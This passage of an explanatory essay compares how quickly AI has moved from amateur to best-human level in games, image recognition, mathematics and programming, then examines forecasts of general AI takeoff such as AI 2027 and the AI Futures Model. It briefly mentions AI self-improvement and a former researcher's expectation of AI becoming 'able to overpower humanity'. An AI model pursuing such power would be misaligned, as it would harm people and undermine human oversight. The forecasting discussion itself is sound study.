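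Automatic checks can also overstate AI's abilities. Models did much worse on METR's less structured tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, METR also found that software projects would reject many changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark.

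Some evidence suggests that checkable answers matter less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, including vaguer ones such as code quality. On a task with an exact score, speeding up a piece of training code, its models achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. On its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, another Claude model judged those successes, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

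Progress on hard-to-check tasks may also look slower than it is. The LessWrong post describes asking twelve models to reproduce an AI safety experiment and marking their code against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass-or-fail, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The post argues that a task can look uncheckable merely because the attempts are too poor to grade. But a correct version of this experiment already existed, so the result is weak evidence about work where experts disagree on what is good.

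The law would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on everything else. Whether it does is one of the two questions in Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. *Breaking Barriers* compares models with and without such training and reports large gains on similar tasks but inconsistent gains elsewhere.

### Language models at chess

Chess is a good test of both ideas because a program can judge any move almost instantly, but most language models are not built to play. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates language models on their games against each other and against engines of known strength. It uses the rating scale of the chess site Lichess, where these models score 100 to 250 points higher than on the official human scale.

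| Model | Released | Lichess rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
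| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |

GPT-4 was rated below 400, the rating of a program that moves at random, because a model forfeits the game if it attempts two illegal moves in a row. The best model in the table has an estimated official rating of about 2132, the level of a strong club player. It would score about 1% against a player with the record human rating of 2882, and Stockfish has passed 3700, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* (2025). According to chessbenchllm, the models will probably do worse against people, who are better at finding systematic weaknesses.

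The test format also greatly affects a model's chess rating. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives o3 a rating of 758 at its lowest reasoning setting, in a test where the model has to request the board and submit moves through a conversation. The organisers of a Kaggle tournament rated o3 at 1686, according to Chessdom. The two rating scales differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 900 points.

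GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct does no reasoning, yet it rated higher than o3 on the Lichess scale, possibly because its training text contained more chess games. Specialised training can also make up for size. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny model only on positions and their best moves, and it was better at solving puzzles than chess-trained language models more than 100 times larger. Tang also used a program to check a general model's proposed moves and send bad ones back. Without further training, this raised the share of legal moves from 19% to 95% and the share of best moves from 1% to 21%.

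Reinforcement learning has worked less well. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) describes two ways to reward a model: one point for finding the best move, or a score equal to the chance of winning that a strong chess network assigns to the chosen move. The second gives useful feedback even when every attempt misses the best move. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that training of this kind levelled off well below expert level, and that its own model did the same. The likely cause was that the models had learned too little about chess beforehand. Training did reduce illegal moves and stopped the model from announcing checkmates that weren't there.

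These experiments used fairly small models, so larger ones may learn more from the same rewards. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* attributes language models' weakness at games to the fact that they aren't built for any particular game. Google's models have improved quickly at chess, but it is unclear how much they practised it. If the gains came from better general reasoning, AI can improve at a skill without a simulator for it, though these models remain far behind programs that trained with one.

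### From simulation to the real world

Robots need simulators because real practice is slow. A robot that repeats a ten-second movement around the clock makes 8,640 attempts a day and needs almost four months to reach a million, if nothing breaks. But a simulator of the physical world is always slightly wrong about things like friction, motor delays and camera noise. A robot hand may learn a grip that works only because the simulated fingers are stickier than the real ones.

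Engineers can measure the real machine and correct the simulator, or they can vary the simulator's properties at random during training. If a robot has learned to cope with many levels of friction, the real level is likely to be within the range it trained on. OpenAI trained its robot hand Dactyl this way.

Table tennis, which Ace learned in simulation, suits this kind of transfer because a few equations describe the ball's flight fairly well and the rules determine who wins each point. Housework is much harder to simulate, because cloth, food and clutter behave in complicated ways, and no simple program can check whether a kitchen is tidy. This may be one reason robots reached professional level at table tennis before they could reliably clean a house.

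### Decades with a perfect simulator

The chess programs of the 1950s already had a perfect simulator, the rules of the game, but used it to look ahead during play, not to learn. Researchers tried to make programs learn from practice long before AlphaZero, and Silver and colleagues list several attempts. NeuroChess, from 1995, used the type of learning that had worked so well for TD-Gammon in backgammon, but won only 13% of its games against the ordinary engine GnuChess. KnightCap reached master level by 2000, with help from hand-set piece values and a strong computer opponent. Meep, from 2009, learned by self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, but by then ordinary engines had already passed the world champion.

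In the 22 years between NeuroChess and AlphaZero, the simulator stayed the same while methods and hardware improved. One important change was how the search handled the network's mistakes. Alpha-beta search picks out the highest and lowest evaluations, so a single large error can decide the move. AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so errors partly cancel out. A perfect simulator was not enough in StarCraft either, where AI had not clearly passed the best players two decades after the game came out.

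A simulator isn't necessary either. By the usual standard, programs went from amateur to superhuman on ImageNet in only three years without one. They learned from labelled pictures, and the training procedure could instantly check each answer against its label. Labels can't generate new pictures, and some are wrong, but they were good enough for this task.

Plentiful, exact feedback from a simulator, test or label comes closer to being necessary for fast progress. AI had it in image labelling and programming contests, where it went from amateur level to the human standard or beyond within about five years. Chess and draughts programs had it too but improved slowly, so a lack of feedback cannot explain those slow cases. How much feedback helps depends on whether researchers have a method that can learn from it and enough computing power to run that method. Where only the feedback is missing,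 a good checker could speed up progress very quickly.

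## Do late starts and heavy spending explain the fast crossings?

The three fastest crossings are also among the most recent. AI entered the human range in ImageNet in 2012, mathematics in 2021 and programming contests in 2022, and took five years or less to cross each one. Every domain it entered before 2000 took about 15 years or more. AI may have crossed the later domains faster because better methods and chips already existed, or because companies had started to spend heavily on AI. But part of the pattern is a selection effect, because any slow crossing that began recently is still unfinished and so isn't counted.

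### The cases side by side

The table uses the usual definitions from the earlier comparisons. At three of the end dates, the AI was not yet superhuman: TD-Gammon was nearly level with the best backgammon players, the 2016 eye-disease program was about level with specialists, and AlphaStar had beaten one strong professional.

| Domain | Start | End | Span (years) | Simulator or checkable answers | Best humans | Effort |
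|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 | Exact simulator | Close to perfect play | Few people, long gaps |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Exact simulator | Far below the limit | Many small teams, and IBM |
| Backgammon | 1974 to 1978 | 1993 | 15 to 19 | Exact simulator | Limit unknown | One or two researchers at a time |
| Limit poker | By 1984 | 2015 | More than 30 | Exact simulator | Distance from the limit unclear | University teams |
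| No-limit poker | By 1984 | 2017 | More than 30 | Exact simulator | Below the limit | University teams |
| Go | By 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Exact simulator | At least two stones below the limit | Small teams, then DeepMind |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, near expert level | 2016 | 20 | Graded photographs | Scored against other specialists | Separate groups, then Google |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 | Exact simulator | Limit unknown | Contest entrants, then DeepMind |
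| Stratego | By 2007 | 2025 | At least 18 | Exact simulator | Below the limit | DeepMind, then six academics |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Labelled pictures | Hardly practised | Many teams in a yearly contest |
| Mathematics | 2021 | 2026 | 5 | Answer keys and Lean | Highly practised, limit unknown | Large companies |
| Programming contests | 2022 | 2026 | 4.5 | Test cases | Highly practised, limit unknown | Large companies |

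The crossings for ImageNet, limit poker, retinopathy, Go and StarCraft all ended between 2015 and 2018, although they started anywhere from the 1980s to 2012. If we assumed that each ended in 2016, we would estimate from the start dates alone that they took 4 years for ImageNet, 18 for StarCraft, 20 for retinopathy, 29 for Go and 32 for limit poker, all within about two years of the actual figures. Within this group, the length of a crossing mostly reflects when AI entered the human range.

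That date depends heavily on how good beginners are. Beginners at Go are so weak that a 1980s computer could match one. Untrained adults have been recognising objects since infancy, and by AI Impacts' count image classifiers needed more than 14 years to match them. By then the classifiers were also close to the level of trained humans.

The end dates also have a common cause. Large neural networks running on fast parallel chips produced the results in ImageNet, retinopathy, Go and StarCraft. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two programs, or roughly tenfold a year. A doubling of chip speed every two years would have supplied about a sixfold increase over the same five years. OpenAI attributes the growth partly to custom hardware, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips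 at once and were willing to pay for them. Limit poker is the exception, because Cepheus used counterfactual regret minimisation and no neural network.

The cluster is less striking under stricter definitions. Programs did not match the best trained person on ImageNet until 2020, poker programs were probably close to the best humans by 2007, and the crossing in StarCraft is still unfinished. AI Impacts also published most of its case studies in 2020, so it could only include crossings that had ended by then.

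### Why recent spans look short

By 2026, a completed span can be at most 14 years in a domain that AI entered in 2012, but up to 69 years in one it entered in 1957. Suppose a third of all domains take 5 years, a third take 20 and a third take 40, whenever AI enters them. Those entered in 1957 would all be finished by now, with an average span of about 22 years. Of those entered in 2012, only the five-year ones would be finished, so the average completed span would be 5 years. Progress would seem about four times as fast in the later group, even though the mix of spans was the same in both.

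Unfinished cases are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks aged between one month and nine and a half years. It counted a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores were too close together to rank reliably and near the best score anyone had achieved. By this standard 29 were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. Saturation isn't the same as passing the best human, but it raises a similar problem, because a list of finished benchmarks favours those that are old or easy.

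Neglected tasks can disappear from the record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks, only 51% of which had results from three or more different dates. The rest provide little evidence of how fast AI was improving.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, can use unfinished cases. An unfinished crossing counts as evidence for as long as we have observed it. Take seven domains that AI entered after 1995. Four are finished: ImageNet after 3 years, programming contests after 4.5, mathematics after 5 and Stratego after 18. Three are not: table tennis after 2 years, Dota 2 after 8 and StarCraft after 28. (Retinopathy is missing because its record starts near expert level.)

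Each time a domain finishes, we multiply the previous estimate by the share of domains still under observation that did not finish. Table tennis drops out after year 2, so six domains are still under observation when ImageNet finishes in year 3.

| Years after entry | Domain that finishes | Domains under observation | Share that continue | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ImageNet | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
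| 4.5 | Programming contests | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 5 | Mathematics | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 18 | Stratego | 2 | 1/2 | 25% |

Three-quarters of the finished domains made the crossing in five years or less, but the estimate falls to half once we account for the unfinished domains. This estimate is fragile because there are so few cases. If we date StarCraft's start to the first programming competition in 2010, its record ends after 16 years and Stratego is the only domain left in year 18. The estimated share of domains still uncrossed after that year then falls from 25% to zero.

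The method also can't distinguish a hard domain from one that researchers have stopped working on. OpenAI ended its Dota 2 training run nine days after beating the world champions, so we can learn little about the difficulty of the full game from most of the eight years since AI reached amateur level.

Progress has probably sped up even after the correction, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Leaving out table tennis, which is only two years in, AI crossed three of the six later domains within five years. It crossed none of the six earlier ones (draughts, chess, backgammon, Go and the two forms of poker) that quickly. If three fast crossings were scattered at random among the twelve domains, all three would land in the later group about 9% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because the same language models were responsible for two of the three fast crossings.

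### What did the money buy?

Atari video games allow an unusually direct comparison of AI progress with and without extra computing power. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) checked his prediction of how well AI would do across about 50 of them, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%. The best median score rose from about 150% in 2016 to 434% in 2017, in line with his prediction, but the 2017 system used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best system with resources comparable to those of 2016 scored 223%. On these figures, only about a quarter of the year's gain came without extra computing power.

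Most cost figures for the better-known game programs are outside estimates. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the cost of repeating AlphaStar's training by multiplying 12 programs by 32 specialised processors, 1,056 hours and $8 an hour. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* makes a similar calculation for the shorter of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) lists the computing used for several programs, including Libratus. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own figures for OpenAI Five.

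| Program | Authors of the main paper | Computing for training | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (poker, 2017) | 2 | 25 million processor-core hours | Not known |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017), three-day run | 17 | About 6,400 specialised chips | $3 million |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | 25 | Up to 1,536 graphics chips, 180 days of training | Not known |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft, 2019) | More than 40 | 384 specialised processors for 44 days | $3.2 million |
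| DeepNash (Stratego, 2022) | 34 | Not known | $3 million to $4.5 million |
| Ataraxos (Stratego, 2025) | 6 | 16 graphics chips for a week, plus 4 for four days | Under $8,000 |
| Generals.io program (2026) | 3 | 4 graphics chips for a week | Not known |

These costs leave out salaries and failed experiments. AlphaStar's also leaves out the 50,400 ordinary processor cores that *Gym-μRTS* (2021) counts.

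Money mattered in Go. Brundage pointed out in a February 2016 post that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors. Adding hardware raised the same software's rating from about 2200, an amateur level, to well over 3000, a professional level.

But Go programs were already improving quickly. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan in a few months by using neural networks. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in about four years. Progress slowed for a while after that, so DeepMind probably brought the crossing forward, though perhaps only by a few years. Companies may also choose problems that look ready to solve, in which case spending is partly a result of progress.

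StarCraft programs improved more abruptly. In 2017 the best program using deep learning came fourth in the annual tournament for StarCraft programs. At the start of that year, Brundage had given even odds that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar did so twelve days before the deadline. But *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that AlphaStar reached the top rank of the public server only when its training started from recorded human games. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) noted that it still wasn't good enough for the world championship.

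Berner and colleagues say the key to success at Dota 2 was running existing training methods on an unprecedented scale. But the team also changed the program more than twenty times during the ten-month training run, so scale alone doesn't explain the result.

Similar amounts of computation led to different results in Go and StarCraft. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum discussion, estimates that AlphaStar's training took about 2 × 10^23 operations, roughly the same as AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaGo Zero was far better than any human at Go, but AlphaStar was still below the best StarCraft players.

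Stratego is the strongest evidence that heavy spending isn't necessary, since Ataraxos cost far less to train than DeepNash and played much better. Sokota and colleagues trained it on about a hundredth as many examples. They used only moves that turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the final program. They also wrote a simulator that runs on graphics chips and can update millions of positions a second. Straka and colleagues used both ideas for Generals.io, with a simulator that produces more than 40 million frames a second on one chip.

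These projects were cheap partly because others had already paid to develop the chips, network designs and training methods they used. Nobody could have built Ataraxos for $8,000 in 2007. Its low final cost therefore shows that a small team can finish a crossing once the tools exist, not that the whole crossing was cheap.

Attention can matter even without much money, as it did in draughts once Schaeffer's group took up the game. The AlexNet and ResNet papers had only three and four authors, but a public contest had drawn many teams to ImageNet, and someone had paid to label its millions of pictures. Google's retinopathy program likewise depended on 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by a panel of 54 doctors.

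### Scoring the explanations

In the next table, "yes" means that the explanation fits the speed AI achieved. For example, chess gets a "no" for simulators because AI had a perfect simulator of the game and still progressed slowly. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Domain | Human ceiling or lack of practice | Growth in computing power | Simulator or checkable answers | Date of entry | Spending and attention |
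|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Draughts | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | No | No |
| Poker | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Go | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the final stretch |
| Retinopathy | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| StarCraft | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Partly |
| Stratego | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No |
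| ImageNet | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Programming contests | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The date of entry has the best score but deserves the least credit. It scores well partly because domains that AI entered recently can have finished only if the crossing was fast. The date also stands in for whatever had changed by then, including chips, methods and budgets. Backgammon is the one clear exception, because programs entered the human range about a decade earlier than in Go yet crossed it faster, reaching the top more than twenty years earlier.

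A few cases count clearly against a single explanation: chess against simulators, programming contests against people's lack of practice, and Stratego against spending.

But some pairs of factors always appear together. Every domain in the table that AI has entered since 2012 had fast-growing computing power behind it, so we can't separate the effect of a late start from the effect of that growth. Nor can we separate computing power from spending in the language-model cases, because companies got most of the extra computing power by buying more chips. In programming and mathematics, the same companies also concentrated their training on problems with checkable answers, so heavy spending coincided with clear feedback. On ImageNet, a late start, plentiful labels and unpractised human competitors all favoured a short span, and any one of them might have been enough to produce it. The table's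 eleven rows are too few to cover the 32 possible combinations of five factors that are each either present or absent.

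## Will general AI pass quickly from ordinary to best-human ability and beyond?

The times discussed so far are each for a single skill. In the skills where language models have finished crossing the human range, they took years, much less time than chess programs took but much more than one argument about general AI suggested. Some writers had argued that an AI with general intelligence would cross the whole range almost at once, because human minds are so alike. Whether AI will go far beyond the best humans within months of matching them depends largely on how well it can do AI research, and forecasts of that are based on little data.

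### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky objected to the usual picture of intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. He argued that the two men would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, because their brains are nearly identical in design. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly expected that building a machine as clever as the village idiot would take longer than improving that machine until it surpassed every human.

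The argument is that AI developers will cross the human range quickly because it is narrow compared with the range of possible minds. This follows only if similar brains also take similar amounts of work to build.

AI Impacts also disputes the first claim, because people's performance at the same task varies widely. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people were all good enough to work or compete in their field, so the gap across the whole population should be wider.

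But small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. If a scientific paper takes eight steps and one researcher is a third better at each, she will produce about ten times as many papers (1.33 to the eighth power). Shockley's finding is therefore compatible with a narrow range of ability.

The decades AI took to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts are more direct evidence. AI Impacts adds the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where IBM's Watson took two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings in 2011, and guessed that crossing the whole human range would have taken at least a decade. Grace argued in 2015 that general ability should not move faster than this. If general ability is a bundle of narrow skills, and each crosses the human range slowly and at a different time, the bundle will cross slowly too. For example, if each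 skill takes five years and AI enters the human range in the first skill 15 years before the last, the whole bundle takes 20 years.

Language models fit this only partly. The same training improved their programming and mathematics together, and in both fields they finished crossing the range of human ability in 2026. But they still fail at visual counting tasks that most adults find easy.

### Why similar brains settle so little

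AI Impacts also argues that differences between people reveal little about how hard it is to improve an AI. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so every population carries many. If some impair the brain, people will differ in ability whether or not the brain is easy to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better.

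Brains with similar structures can differ greatly in ability. To take an extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has nearly the same structure as a living person's, yet nobody would conclude that an AI as capable as the first is almost as capable as the second. The mutation argument also weakens the opposite inference, that a wide spread of human ability means AI developers have a long way to go.

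Another objection, from a commenter on Grace's post, is that chess ratings reflect training at least as much as general intelligence. The commenter compared this to training a language model on general text and then on questions about British history. The second stage would raise the model's history scores a great deal, and matching that rise without it might take 20 years of AI progress. Those 20 years would reflect the value of studying history, not the distance between a dull mind and a brilliant one. Competitive games may be especially misleading, since people may prefer games that reward practice.

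To separate the two, we would need to compare how fast people learn something new. In an experiment from the 1960s, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The best humans were about as far ahead of the children as the children were ahead of the monkeys, or much further ahead if we compare ratios. But much of the human gap may be due to age, so the experiment is weak evidence about differences between adults.

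The objection explains why slow progress in chess is weak evidence about general AI, but it doesn't show that general AI will improve quickly. It also matters less in practice, because employers and governments care about what an AI can do after training.

### How much would a bigger brain help?

Grace herself gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Human thinking may benefit more from extra computing power than chess programs do. Each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, whereas she roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300:

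1. The SD of human brain size is about 10% of the average, so a doubling is about 7 SDs on a logarithmic scale (ln 2 / ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3).
2. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so 7 SDs of size go with about 2 SDs of intelligence.
3. Human chess ratings span about 2,000 points, or roughly 7 SDs, which makes one SD about 300 points.
4. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess strength, 2 SDs of intelligence are worth about one SD in chess, or 300 points.

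Grace calls each of these correlations problematic. The fourth step also depends on what "half of the variation" means. The usual statistical sense implies a correlation of 0.71, not 0.5, which raises the answer to about 400 points. The first step is a bigger problem, because almost nobody has a brain near 7 SDs above the average size. The estimate extends a weak trend among ordinary people far beyond the data. It also assumes that larger brains cause higher intelligence, though good health in childhood could contribute to both.

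If the figure were right, the human range in chess would span about 7 doublings of computing power, compared with 34 to 68 at the rates for chess programs. The computing power used to train language models doubles every 5.2 months, so 7 doublings would take about three years. Programs that learn seem to gain more from computing power than the chess engines Grace had in mind, though perhaps not as much as the 150 points per doubling that Jones found in Hex.

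### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He later clarified that he had misjudged how long AI would take to get from one apparent level to the other. He had not changed his mind about how much room there is above the human level.

He also defended part of his view, arguing that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, he said, both from 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on the question, apparently about when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

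Critics replied that five years is far longer than he had led people to expect. He had predicted a sudden rise in AI's capability and defined "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades. A former colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute remembered expecting AI to go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The blogger Scott Alexander had illustrated such a leap with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, about five years after AI systems were struggling with primary-school exercises.

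The 7% figure is also hard to interpret, because a small percentage can mean either that AI crossed the human range quickly or that it took a long time to reach it. In draughts, crossing the human range took 38 of the 43 years between the first program and the world title, or 88%. On ImageNet, it took 3 of the 17 years after LeNet, or 18%.

His date for the village-idiot level matters more. If AI reached that level in 2024, then about two years later it was solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. That would be very fast by the standards of any game. But the date is debatable, since GPT-4 already outscored most people on many exams in 2023, and in September 2026 the best models were still only about average at abstract puzzles.

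Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say language models have been slow to cross the human range because they learn by imitating human writing. Ordinary writing is plentiful, so models easily reach an ordinary level, but they have far less writing by geniuses to imitate. On this view, an AI that learned in another way might still pass through the human range quickly. Others replied that measured progress had not slowed once models reached ordinary human level, and if anything had sped up. No general-purpose system has yet made a sudden leap past the human range, but that doesn't rule out one by some future kind of AI.

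The original argument also relied on AI improving itself. No chess program ever designed its successor, so the games provide no evidence about self-improvement. AI Impacts acknowledges that it could make progress from ordinary to best-human ability much faster than past cases suggest.

### How AI 2027 uses the human range as a ruler

The best-known recent forecast of how quickly AI will pass human ability is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research until progress "plows through the human level sometime in mid-2027", as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, and AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

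*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides this rise into four milestones. It assumes that the first arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training then stays constant, so all further progress comes from better software. It defines "human-only years" as the time researchers would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of software research | Human-only years to the next milestone | Forecast years with AI's help |
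|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best engineer | 5 times | 4, or none if the coder already has the other skills | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human researcher | 25 times | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | The same job, vastly better than the best human | 250 times | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times | | |

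The first two must also work much faster than people and be cheap enough to run in large numbers. For the third, Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly better" using the range of human ability. The AI must surpass the best researcher at a leading AI company by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, that gap is two doublings. The AI must then be four doublings above the best researcher, making it worth 16 of the best or 64 median ones.

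The estimate of 19 years extends the same ruler to research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have accumulated 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace when AI matches a median researcher. They guess that people would need another 5 years to get it to the level of the best, bringing the total to 15, or 1.5 times as much. A gap twice as large should then require multiplying the total by 1.5 twice more:

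15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

This figure has a very wide 80% interval, from 2.3 to 380 years. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the guess of 5 years, which has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The formula gives 11 × 1.1² − 11 ≈ 2.3 years for a guess of 1 year and 35 × 3.5² − 35 ≈ 394 years for a guess of 25.

AI's help then cuts the 19 years to about four months. A constant 25-fold speed-up would cut them to nine months, but the speed-up grows towards 250 as the AI improves. If it rises by the same percentage with each year of work completed, the time is

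(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years

This matches the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, and the same calculation gives 0.16 years for the last step. The simulation's 80% interval runs from about two weeks to 56 years, so the forecast allows for both an almost immediate jump and a longer wait than in chess.

The speed-up estimates are based mostly on judgement. Multiplying together the benefits of better planning, fewer bugs and so on gave a speed-up of 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They preferred two methods based on small surveys, which gave 26 and 24 times. In one survey, eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median, and their median answer was 6.25 times.

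Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the group finished this forecast late, when changing the scenario would have taken a lot of work. The forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly explained the group's reasoning, so these calculations did not generate the scenario, either.

### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025 the group replaced these calculations with a larger model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human at research judgement, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Research judgement, which the group calls "research taste", is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results.

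Unlike its predecessor, the new model lets computing power keep growing and treats computing power for experiments as a limit on research. It also corrects a mistake in the earlier model of when coding would be automated, which implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder. Under Lifland's central assumptions, these and other changes moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

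What happens after that depends on a race between two rates. As software improves, further improvements become harder to find, but AI's research judgement also gets better. If S is software efficiency and experiments stay constant, its growth rate is proportional to

S^(m − β)

where m measures how quickly judgement improves with S and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If m is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating through better judgement alone. With m at 0.6 and β at 0.5, every doubling of S makes growth about 7% faster. With m at 0.4, every doubling makes it about 7% slower.

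In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's central case, judgement alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten take a little over three years at the old ratio and about 26 years at the new one. Growing computing power and better coding would shorten the 26 years. The uncertainty is again large. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

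The model's estimate of how quickly judgement improves is based on how quickly AI has crossed the human range on various measures in the past, which is the kind of data that chess and programming contests provide. The estimate may overstate how quickly AI's research judgement will improve, because progress is easiest to measure where answers can be checked, and good research judgement is hard to check.

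### Does research judgement keep rising by the same ratio?

The model assumes that each standard deviation (SD) of research judgement multiplies the value a researcher gets from an experiment by the same factor. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, so the factor is about 1.5 per SD. A superintelligent AI researcher, three times as far above the median at 9.3 SDs, would get 3.7³, or about 51, times as much as the median researcher.

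We can't check whether this is realistic by studying people, because if ability follows a bell curve, the best of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be only about 6.7 SDs above the average. The group asked 12 people about differences within the human range, and their answers fitted a constant ratio well. The model also includes an upper limit, which makes judgement improve more slowly as AI approaches it. But neither the survey nor the limit shows whether the ratio holds at 9 SDs, as the forecast assumes.

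Another objection is that researchers acquire judgement by running experiments, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on, so it isn't a general ability that an AI can have more of. If so, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for results before its judgement improved, and the supply of computing power for experiments would matter more. On the other hand, the model averages judgement across a company's researchers, which may understate the influence of a few outstanding ones who set the direction for everyone else.

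### The revisions of 2026

The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to 75%.

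In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward the group's forecasts for an automated coder, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human coding staff. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons for software tasks had been growing faster than the group had assumed.

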